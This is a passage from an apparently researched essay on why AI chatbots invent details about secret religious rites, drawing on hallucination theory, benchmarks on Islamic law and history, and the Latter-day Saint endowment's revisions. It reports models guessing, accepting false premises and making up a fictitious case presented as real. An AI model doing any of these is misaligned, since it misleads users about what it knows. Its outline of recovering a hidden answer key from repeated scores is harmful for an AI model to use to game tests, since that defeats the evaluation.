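Moore had found similar variation in an earlier experiment, when she put questions about Jonestown and the CIA to four AI platforms, with two computer users as a control. She also thinks that ChatGPT picked up Strain's critical tone. When another contributor, Danielle Redifer, told ChatGPT about her feelings for the people who had lived and died at Jonestown, its replies became increasingly sympathetic, as if it were trying to become her friend and counsellor.

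Strain concluded that ChatGPT was avoiding the Institute's website. But only the first answer in his transcript lists any sources, so a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT answered most of his questions without looking anything up. Some models do seem to draw on specialist material about Jonestown. Moore reports that ChatGPT gave Shannon Howard, who makes a podcast on Jonestown, answers that appeared to reflect the podcast's contents.

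### Why a model guesses

ChatGPT could have said that it did not know of any deaths. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes models likely to guess and that the usual tests then discourage developers from correcting this. They open their paper with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

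They base their argument about pretraining on a comparison between writing statements and judging them. A program that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write some false ones if it has to write birthdays.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The language model itself serves as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The model's rate of generating errors then has a lower limit:

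error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from.

1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates these errors at least a share *a* of the time.
2. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training text. The quantity δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and the share of the training text that they make up. The model must therefore give rejected statements a total probability of at least *b* − δ.
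3. Rejected valid statements can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, because none has more than 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.
4. Adding the two amounts gives *a* + *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. Since each half of the test counts equally, *a* + *b* is twice the misclassification rate.

The subtracted terms are often small. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday, so |*V*|/|*E*| is close to zero. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because the model can still improve by scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down as long as a gap remains.

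### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out spellings from general patterns, but not arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, the name of a guard or the number of people in an escape party. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second limit from singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more to find. Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the fraction of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. In the same way, if a large share of the facts in the training text appear only once, many similar facts are probably missing from it, and a model can only guess at those. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and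 colleagues expect a base model, one that has been through pretraining only, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem guarantees a lower minimum than that. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus three terms, two of which are small for birthdays. The third is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.12 for a million examples, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20% to roughly 8%, and about 0.015 for 100 million.

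### A penalty for wrong answers

Developers could train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but its test scores would fall. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained invented details.

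Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Their paper gives it as 2, which appears to be a slip, since their formula gives a penalty of 2 at a threshold of two-thirds.

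If a model has a 50% chance of being right about the size of an escape party, a guess earns 0.5 points on average under ordinary grading. With the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the guess averages 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the model does better to abstain. A guess with a 75% chance of being right averages 0, and one with a 90% chance averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Some school exams already work this way, and older versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add the same rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate honesty test would have little effect if models that abstain kept scoring lower on all the other benchmarks.

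In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again attributed hallucinations to next-word prediction and tests that reward accuracy alone. The code released with the article, *Reproducing the experiments*, puts 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. Others can repeat this test, unlike Strain's conversation.

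### Objections to the argument

The assumption that training text is free of errors fits writing about secret rites badly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training text contains errors and half-truths, and they expect models trained on it to do worse than their limits suggest. Some of the resulting mistakes are faithful copies of false sources rather than guesses, as when a model repeats a forged oath found in fifty books.

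*Innovation* (2026) makes a related point about an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the singleton result builds. In that framework, a statement counts as a fact simply because it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text is drawn. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia. By this definition, the forged oath would be a fact, and a true account of a ceremony that no member had written down would be a hallucination. The 2025 paper allows for a set of errors that does not depend on the documents, so the forged oath can count as false, but it assumes that no such falsehood occurs in the training text.

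The argument about tests proves that guessing is the best way to score well when "I don't know" earns nothing, but it doesn't prove that current models guess for this reason. Jung and Gonen's six small models differed widely in how often they invented answers, although their developers presumably all cared about much the same benchmarks. Individual developers' choices must therefore account for much of the difference. Kalai and colleagues could accept this, because they do not think invention is inevitable. In a plain-language summary of their paper, they write that models can abstain when uncertain, even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

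A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and trains the model on rated answers, can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

Descriptions of rites are also much longer than birthdays. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. ChatGPT's account of the "Red Brigade" made claims about its purpose, weapons, size and members. A good answer would have stated some of these, qualified others and left out the rest. A single mark for the whole answer gives a model little guidance on how to do that.

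Nor does retrieval remove the incentive. If a search finds nothing decisive, a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cause of some invented answers. They traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person. They found that features for declining to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, and that features that respond to well-known names suppressed them.

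When asked which sport Michael Jordan played, the model recognised his name, its tendency to decline went away, and it correctly answered basketball. It did not recognise Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, and declined to name his sport. When the researchers then activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

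The same process can go wrong without interference when a model has learned a name but not the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written.

Stoen's supposed death could be an error of this kind. He is prominent in the history of Peoples Temple, so a model may recognise his name without having reliable details of his life. Freemasonry is even more familiar, and recognising it could keep a model from answering "I don't know" even when the question is about the wording a particular lodge used in a particular decade. Both explanations are speculative. Nobody has traced Strain's conversation in this way, and the Anthropic researchers stress that their method captures only part of what happens inside the model.

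### How often recent models invent answers

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which records whether a model answers factual questions correctly, answers them wrongly or abstains. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates on the test for three models from 2026: 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

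The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, out of those it failed to get right. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so its 86% rate applies to the remaining 43%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 37% of the whole test. Live in the Future divides 86 by 57 and reports about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct ratio is about 0.65. This mistake is a reason to treat the site's figures with some caution. All three developers have also announced newer models since.

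These rates do not apply directly to obscure religious details. If a model knew only 10% of the details that people asked about a little-known rite, and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would invent answers to about 32% of the questions at Claude Opus 4.7's rate and about 77% at GPT-5.5's. Even a model that abstains fairly often would give many false details, because it would know so few true ones.

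The rate could also fall if models detect a wholly unfamiliar subject more easily than a single wrong detail. Jung and Gonen's results give this some support, since models that abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain on rare ones. The rate could rise if a famous name makes a model less cautious, or if exposures and forum posts give it plenty of material to repeat. Benchmarks on religion are closer to the subject than general tests, but they also need an answer key, and the people who could write one for the reserved parts of a rite have promised to keep those parts secret.

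## Tests of models on religious law, doctrine and history

No published benchmark appears to test language models on initiatory rites or other restricted knowledge. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) reviews earlier tests of religious AI, which measure knowledge of Islamic texts and law, professed values, moral conduct under temptation, and how often models bring up religion. None of these tests covers secret rites. The closest tests cover Islamic law, Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and the history of past societies.

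### Rulings by school

Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which agree on much but sometimes give different rulings. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents FiqhQA, a benchmark in which models must give the ruling of a named school. Its 120 questions cover subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question has an answer for every school in English and Arabic, which makes 960 question-answer pairs.

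One question is about the funeral prayer for a person whose body is absent. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that Islamic law does not prescribe this prayer, and the other two hold that it does. A chatbot that told a Maliki to say the prayer would be repeating a genuine ruling from another school, and someone who looked the ruling up would find respected jurists defending it.

Assigning a ritual to the wrong body is the same kind of mistake. If a chatbot put one fraternal order's oath into another's ceremony, a search would confirm that the oath exists, but the reader would also have to check which order used it. Shared vocabulary makes that check harder. Atif and colleagues note that *wajib*, a word for an obligatory act, has a specific meaning in the Hanafi school that it doesn't have in the others. Different fraternal orders likewise use words such as "degree" for different things.

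Atif and colleagues took the rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference work on Islamic law. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned them into questions and answers, which people then checked. GPT-4o also marked the answers of all six models tested, including its own. On a sample, its marks agreed with human markers' almost as well as the humans' marks agreed with one another.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were fully correct. The columns for the four schools are for questions in English.

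| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | English average | Arabic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Allam | 27 | 22 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| Aya Expanse | 15 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 15 | 7 |

These figures understate the models' accuracy, because an answer could count as only partly correct if it added relevant information that the question didn't ask for. Of GPT-4o's English answers, 17% were entirely wrong. All the models are also old now.

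GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. Gemini also scored higher on Hanafi rulings (50%) than on Maliki ones (34%), although they write that it showed no such gap. The answer key may also have contributed. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. Similar faults in the other schools' entries could have gone unnoticed and lowered the models' scores. However, Fanar did no better on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones, so the key is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

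FiqhQA doesn't report how many of the wrong answers matched a different school's ruling. Comparing each wrong answer with the other three schools' answers to the same question would show this. It would be the closest available measure of how often models attribute a real practice to the wrong group.

### When models admit that they don't know

Atif and colleagues cite a proverb, popular among Muslim jurists, that a person who says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. To test whether models would say it, they gave the three best models 12 of the questions for each school in each language. They told each model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail".

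Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. In English it abstained on 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. GPT-4o was more cautious when given a stronger warning, but still got 30% of the Arabic questions wrong. With the same warning, Fanar abstained on 84% of the Arabic questions and 4% of the English ones.

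Fanar admitted ignorance far more readily in Arabic than in English. Each percentage is based on only 48 answers, but a gap of 80 points is too large to be chance.

Atif and colleagues describe Gemini's behaviour in Arabic as reliable, but the model probably withheld many answers that would have been useful. Without the warning, it had given fully correct answers to 26% of the full set of Arabic questions and partly correct answers to 51%. Withholding answers may be worthwhile for a secret rite, where a reader has little chance of noticing an error, but it seems less attractive for a question about fasting, which a local scholar can answer.

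### Exact details and broad principles

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers seven Sunni and Shi'i schools of law. An associate professor of Islamic law read 38 legal works written over about 1,200 years and extracted 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 718 test items under the professor's supervision. Nine models answered without retrieval, and OpenAI's o3 compared their answers with the answer key. Two other experts in Islamic law independently marked a sample of 140 answers and mostly agreed with each other and with o3.

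GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of answers correct and a hallucination rate of 21.25%, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Both figures are unweighted averages over 13 types of task, so a type with 5 items counts as much as one with 267. Working back from the scores for each type gives 553 of the 718 items answered correctly (77%) and hallucinations on 123 (17%).

The benchmark also counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with any partly correct answer that contains something invented. A mistaken "no" is therefore a hallucination, although it contains no invented detail. The marking did not always follow this rule. On questions about legal maxims, GPT-5 gave four incorrect answers, but the results list only one hallucination.

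The differences between tasks are more relevant to secret rites than the overall score. GPT-5 correctly answered 78% of the questions about the reason behind a ruling, but only 47% of those that asked for the conditions a jurist set for a contract, and 47% of those that asked whether an author cited other jurists and, if so, which. Elmahjub and colleagues think that models can reason about broad principles but invent plausible conditions when they lack the exact text. A ceremony consists largely of exact details, such as who speaks and in what order, so a model that understands initiation well in general could still get most of them wrong.

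The largest group of questions asked whether a named book discusses a given topic. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of these right, but only 21% of the questions about who wrote the books. The high score looks misleading, most likely because the correct answer was nearly always "yes". A model that answered "yes" every time, as ChatGPT did to ten consecutive questions about Jonestown, would score well on such a test.

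The models rarely abstained. When given worked examples, GPT-5 declined to answer one of 718 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27, more than any other model, and 22 of those were questions about which jurists an author cites, a subject it knew poorly. It should still have abstained more often.

### Questions that contain a mistake

The benchmark includes 51 questions with a false premise. One calls a book from a different school a "major Maliki work" and asks what makes its method typically Maliki. Here the user makes the kind of error that models made in FiqhQA, assigning material to the wrong school, and the model has to notice. A person who confused two fraternal orders might ask a similar question about a ceremony.

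Llama 4 Maverick was also asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. He required six. The model filled the list to the requested eight, including a condition that the seller must be able to deliver the goods. It added that someone should check the exact eight against Hanafi sources, repeating the wrong number.

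With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only 4 of the 51 false premises, and GPT-5 accepted 9. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40%, although the paper's abstract says six. Models that accepted more false premises tended to score lower overall (correlation −0.87), presumably because a model can't reject the premise unless it knows whose book it is.

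Newer models seem to handle some false claims well. Kadous and Olsen gave eight systems everyday moral dilemmas, then put pressure on the first answer with a follow-up message, which in some cases misquoted a religious ruling. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Ultra gave better advice after the misquotation because they checked the ruling. Qwen3-235B tended to accept the misquotation.

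Kadous and Olsen also found a case in which retrieval did harm. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslim users, retrieved a teaching that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace between people, and used it to help a user invent affectionate messages from one estranged brother to the other. The underlying model, given only a page of guidance, refused and wrote truthful alternatives. Checking the quotation alone would not have revealed the problem, because the teaching was genuine. A chatbot can mislead in the same way if it quotes an exposure of a rite accurately but applies it to the wrong lodge or decade.

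### Why some scores are much higher

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8%, while the weakest model averaged 39.8%. Part of the benchmark tests whether a model favours one school of law, and preferences varied between models. A user who asks for "the Islamic ruling" without naming a school may therefore get different schools' answers from different chatbots.

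The gap between 93.8% and the scores on IslamicLegalBench may partly reflect question format rather than a few months of improvement in the models. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to pick it out, whereas someone who asks a chatbot what happens at an initiation offers no options. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance collapsed when questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, when researchers removed material that might have been in the training data, and when the questions covered history outside the West. Questions about secret rites combine these difficulties, since they are open-ended and few reliable sources exist.

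Leading models score equally high on multiple-choice tests of Buddhist history. In an ongoing project that compiles its own questions, the best models of August 2026 answered more than 90% of 250 questions correctly, while several small models that run on a personal computer scored between 58% and 70%. Someone asking about a secret rite might use a small model for privacy, and would get noticeably worse answers.

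### Latter-day Saint history and doctrine

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) includes researchers from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Slides on its first results include a chart of accuracy over time on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. The consortium concludes that AI systems "don't monotonically improve" in their knowledge of religion, meaning that a later model can score lower than an earlier one.

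Only the slides appear to be public, and they do not identify who wrote the answer key or show how the consortium marked the answers. BYU reports that CEFE-AI has posted three papers and some initial datasets, but describes the papers as covering religious bias and the exclusion of religious topics. For example, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, asked 20 models about converting from one religion to another and measured how encouraging the replies were. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions to 27 models and recorded whether they mentioned religion. A model could do well on both tests with very little knowledge of Latter-day Saint doctrine.

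The missing answer key matters because the consortium has close ties to the church. According to Sinai and Synapses, the idea for the project came from the church. BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias* reports that Gong, a member of the church's Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, announced it. These ties don't make the key wrong, and church historians may know the material better than anyone. But Latter-day Saints and their critics disagree about parts of the church's history, so a reader needs to know whose answers counted as correct. Some answers also change over time, including those about the temple endowment, which the church has revised.

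Models could have scored lower for reasons other than forgetting. A newer model may abstain more often. Gemini's cautious Arabic answers to FiqhQA would look very poor on such a chart, although almost none were wrong. A newer model may also be smaller and cheaper.

Changes in how researchers run a test can affect the results just as much. In the Buddhist history project, GPT-OSS-120B answered 77 of 210 questions correctly in April 2026 and 199 of 250 in August. If it had repeated its April performance and answered all 40 added questions correctly, it would have scored only 117. The model had presumably not changed, so the difference probably came from the software or settings. CEFE-AI's result is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies without the scores and the names of the models.

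### Recorded absence and inferred absence

The most useful idea for judging claims about secret rites is the distinction between direct evidence and inference used in a history test, *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 entries from Seshat, a databank of more than 600 past societies, into questions about whether a society had some feature, such as writing, at a given time. The four possible answers are "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". "Present" and "absent" mean that evidence points directly to the feature or its absence. The "inferred" answers mean that direct evidence is thin or missing and that scholars have relied on indirect clues.

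Research assistants supervised by established scholars coded the answers from published scholarship. Outside experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries by the time the benchmark appeared in 2024. Hauser and colleagues expected a similar review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

Seven models took the test, and the best, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's separate scores on the four answers, so always choosing the most common one doesn't help. Without this correction, GPT-4-Turbo scored 53%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page. It scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. Its score was lower on this test partly because the societies are obscure and partly because of the answer options. If the key lists a society's writing as "inferred absent", a model that chooses "absent"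 still gets no credit.

These results are old, and the best systems of late 2026 may well do better. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with other models on historical questions.

The statement that an initiation has no oath could mean that a reliable description of the whole ceremony contains none, or that no public source mentions one. A chatbot can easily confuse the two. The lack of a public mention is weak evidence against an oath, because participants who swore an oath of secrecy would be unlikely to write about it.

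In many such cases even "inferred absent" would be too confident, and the right answer would be "unknown". Seshat records what scholars do not know, but the benchmark uses only entries with one of the four answers. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can judge the strength of evidence, but not whether it can recognise that there is too little evidence to answer.

### A course at Heidelberg

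In the winter of 2025–26, students at Heidelberg University tried to turn ChatGPT into a digital scholar of religion. Prohl (2026), in *ChatGPT in the Study of Religion*, describes how her class wrote a long reusable prompt and gave the model texts they had chosen and read beforehand. This was a teaching project with no answer key, and the participants judged the output themselves.

Prohl reports that different versions of ChatGPT produced different texts from the same instructions, and that earlier conversations also affected the results. ChatGPT could not keep a bibliography consistent between stages of the work, so the participants had to verify the references elsewhere. Prohl does not say how many errors there were.

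She includes a sample article on "tradwives", women who promote traditional domestic roles on social media. It opens with a young woman kneading dough in front of her smartphone and quotes comments on her video. A commentary in German below the article points out that the influencer and the comments are fictitious, and calls this a serious flaw. The article itself does not disclose this and reads like a scholar's description of a video she has watched.

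ChatGPT made up a typical case instead of describing an actual one, even though the class had given it real sources. Tradwives post in public, so a reader can search for the video and not find it, but an equally vivid scene from inside a lodge would be much harder to disprove.

### The answer-key problem

The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark Executive Summary* (2025) proposes that chatbots answer questions about each tradition from the consensus of its adherents. This is a workable way to write an answer key for public doctrine, although adherents may disagree and may prefer a flattering answer. The method fails for secret rites because the adherents who know the answers have promised not to reveal them.

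A benchmark on secret rites would need an answer key that describes the real ceremonies. Publishing the key would disclose the rites, and future models would learn them from it. The questions alone could also reveal a lot. For example, anyone who read "What does the candidate drink from the silver cup?" would learn that the candidate drinks from a silver cup.

Researchers could instead keep the answer key secret. Elmahjub and colleagues similarly withhold 80% of their items so that developers cannot train models on them. But their answers come from books that other scholars can read, so a sceptic could build a comparable test. With a secret rite, outsiders would have to trust whoever held the key, because they could not tell whether it was accurate, whether it described the current ceremony, or whether the group had altered it to mislead them. Two insiders could mark the answers independently,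 as the two legal experts did, but their agreement would not reassure anyone who suspected the whole group.

Even if an order keeps its answer key secret, developers may be able to work it out from the scores. Suppose the key covers 50 yes-or-no questions and the order gives developers only the total number of correct answers. A developer first submits "yes" to everything, which reveals how many of the true answers are "yes". It then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. The total goes up if the true answer is "no" and down if it is "yes". Repeating this for the other questions reveals the whole key in at most 50 submissions. The order could limit the number of attempts or publish only rounded scores, but the results would then be less informative. It would also have to send its questions to the companies that run the models, unless it tested only models on its own computers.

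Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about orders they have made up, much as Jung and Gonen did with invented holidays. The correct response to any question about the ceremony is that no such order is known, and publishing that answer discloses nothing. Such a test would measure how readily a model invents a rite, but not how accurately it describes real ones. It could also be too easy, because a model may abstain on an unfamiliar name and still answer confidently about the Freemasons.

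## The Latter-day Saint temple endowment and its revisions

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has revised the temple endowment many times since 1842, and accounts of several versions are in print and online. This history could confuse a model, a problem that doesn't arise with an invented order because it has no past.

### The church's own account

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *About the Temple Endowment* describes a ceremony in two parts. Members first go through the initiatory ordinances individually, receiving blessings and permission to wear the temple garment, underclothing that they promise to wear for life. The second part takes place in a group. Films and temple workers tell a story that runs from the creation and Adam and Eve's fall, through Christ's atonement and a later apostasy, to the restoration of the true faith. Participants make five covenants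 with God and finish in the celestial room, where they symbolically return to his presence. Members go through the endowment once for themselves and can repeat it on behalf of the dead.

Members promise to keep only part of the endowment ceremony secret. Religion News Service's *More Jesus, less touching* (2023) leaves out the "signs and tokens" because participants covenant not to reveal them. According to the church's General Handbook, which LDS365 quotes, members may discuss the ceremony's basic purposes and doctrine and their spiritual feelings about it. They should not discuss the information they promise in the temple not to reveal, or discuss the ceremony's symbols outside the temple.

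In *The Development of the Mormon Temple Endowment Ceremony* (1987), the historian David John Buerger similarly interpreted the vows as covering certain names, signs, tokens and penalties. He considered members' silence about everything else a custom. A chatbot that refused to name the five covenants would therefore be stricter than the church, but one that described the signs would disclose what every participant has promised to keep secret.

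### The revisions

Buerger dates the first endowment to 4 and 5 May 1842, when Joseph Smith, the church's founder, administered it to nine men above his store in Nauvoo, Illinois. Members had already used the word "endowment" in Kirtland, Ohio, in the 1830s for the spiritual gifts they experienced when they dedicated their first temple. A model could easily describe the simpler washings and anointings of Kirtland as part of the later rite.

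The official history quotes Smith on the first Nauvoo session, but Buerger writes that Willard Richards composed the quotation in April 1845, after Smith's death, reportedly from a brief and incomplete record. A chatbot that gave the passage as Smith's own words would be misattributing it, even if it copied the official history accurately.

The church has changed the ceremony at least six times since 1990, if a poorly documented revision of 2005 is included.

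| Date | Reported change | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | The church dropped women's vow to obey their husbands, a scene with a preacher in Satan's pay, and gestures representing penalties for disclosure | Interviews with members and former members; the church confirmed that changes had occurred |
| 2005 | The washing and anointing became more symbolic | A list by a critic of the church |
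| January 2019 | Women and men began to make the same covenants; Eve received more lines | Press and social media; a general statement from the church |
| July 2020 | Not disclosed | A statement from the church |
| February 2023 | An explanation of the covenants moved to the start; film replaced some live roles | Off-the-record interviews and social media |
| August 2024 | The church cut repetition and about 15 minutes | Members who had attended |

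Outsiders could learn a good deal about the 1990 revision without official details. *Prince's Research Excerpts* reproduces the press coverage. The New York Times found members who would not describe the ceremony but said the reports were "pretty factual" or "not inaccurate". Their statements are better evidence than a former member's word alone, though they do not show which details were right.

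The reports also disagreed. The New York Times reported that the church had dropped women's face veils, while the Los Angeles Times reported that women still wore them at certain points. The Associated Press wrote that women now vowed to obey God rather than their husbands. The Los Angeles Times added that they pledged to listen to their husbands' advice. Religion News Service supports this account of the pledge, reporting that the church removed a promise to "hearken" to husbands in 2019. A chatbot trained on the Associated Press report could produce the false claim that the 1990 revision ended the difference between women's and men's promises.

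Church officials then summoned most of the members the newspapers had quoted, although reporters believed none of them had broken a vow. Officials reprimanded one man and asked another person to surrender the document that admits members to temples. Two others, Robert Rees and Lavina Fielding Anderson, described their conversations as friendly or positive. Anderson, who was about to become editor of the *Journal of Mormon History*, said she was glad to have affirmed the changes rather than leave reporters to quote only known detractors. If faithful members keep quiet, the text available to a model will come disproportionately from people who have left.

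Sandra Tanner writes in *Summary of Major Changes in the LDS Temple Ritual from 1842-2005* that the washing and anointing changed from a full bath to a symbolic anointing of a clothed person. Tanner is a longtime critic of the church, so this is a hostile source, but it gives references that a reader can check. The entry covers the whole change in one undated sentence, so a reader can't tell which part of it belongs to the 2005 revision.

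Church leaders have recently acknowledged revisions without describing them. In a January 2019 statement, reproduced in Church News' *First Presidency releases statement on temples* (2019), they wrote that there would be "no end to such adjustments". In *A Message from the First Presidency on Changes to the Temple Endowment* (2020), they mentioned the "simple, symbolic actions" that accompany covenants but did not say whether these had changed. Temples were then reopening in phases during the pandemic, and Religion News Service later inferred that measures to reduce touching had become permanent.

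That inference comes from the most detailed public account of the 2023 revision, which relied on memory because members do not take notebooks or recorders into the temple. One woman recalled a film in which two women demonstrated part of the ceremony, and another recalled two men. Religion News Service suspected that there were at least two versions. Freemasonry varies more, since its ceremony can differ from place to place. Within a week, readers had sent in corrections about the wording and the order of the days of creation. The article nevertheless describes the 2019 changes as the most recent, overlooking the 2020 revision.

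Reports of the ceremony's length, which is not secret, are also hard to reconcile. In February 2023, Religion News Service put it at 90 to 105 minutes and wrote that the ceremony had once lasted between three and nine hours. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Latter-day Saint temple ceremony changes — again* (2024) reported that the August 2024 revision cut roughly 15 minutes and brought the ceremony close to an hour. Subtracting 15 minutes from the 2023 figure leaves 75 to 90 minutes, so either at least one figure is imprecise or the ceremony had already become shorter before the 2024 revision.

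When the Tribune asked about the 2024 changes, a church spokesperson referred it to the 2020 statement. The newspaper counted at least four sets of significant changes in five and a half years. The gaps between them were about 18, 31 and 18 months, and more than two years have passed since the last. Another revision would not be surprising, so even an answer that matched every report from 2024 might not describe the current ceremony.

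### What the church now publishes

The church began officially disclosing details of the endowment long before the recent changes. In 1911 its leaders asked James E. Talmage to write a book on temples, and the church published it the next year. Buerger quotes the book's summary of the endowment, which outlines the story and mentions promises of chastity, charity and devotion to the truth. *Understanding Our Covenants with God* (2012), published in the church's magazine Ensign, lists texts to study on the principles behind the covenants. The principles listed include obedience, sacrifice, the law of the gospel and chastity.

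The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS temple ceremonies change again* (2023) reports that in 2018 the church released a video explaining the endowment and showing temple clothing. According to Religion News Service, the apostle David Bednar listed the five covenants in a public talk in 2019, and the church added them to its handbook in 2021. Dialogue, an independent Mormon journal, describes the church as much more transparent but still withholding the keywords and symbols.

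The published list has also changed. The wording the Tribune quoted in February 2023 defined the law of the gospel as the higher law that Jesus taught on earth. Newer handbook text, reproduced by the B. H. Roberts Foundation, defines the same covenant as exercising faith, repenting daily, receiving ordinances, enduring to the end, and loving God and one's neighbour. Religion News Service reported that the 2023 ceremony had added the commandments to love God and neighbour, so the church may have revised its public definition to match.

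The old definition is still on the website Mormonr. A chatbot that quoted it would be quoting a genuine official text, which a reader could find in seconds. A chatbot that combined the old definition of one covenant with the new definition of another would still be drawing entirely on official sources. This could matter to members because, according to the Latter-day Saint blog Times and Seasons, the handbook's text is the first official definition of the law of the gospel in recent history.

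### How an old version stays in a model

Pages describing older versions of the endowment probably outnumber those describing the current one, though nobody appears to have counted. The older descriptions have had decades to spread, and the church gives no official details of the newest version. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *The Tanners discuss various changes to the temple endowment* reproduces part of a 1987 book in which Jerald and Sandra Tanner published an account of the ceremony as it was before the 1990 revision. In the foundation's *David John Buerger writes on similarities*, Buerger observes that published accounts come from disaffected members, but adds that this does not necessarily make them unreliable.

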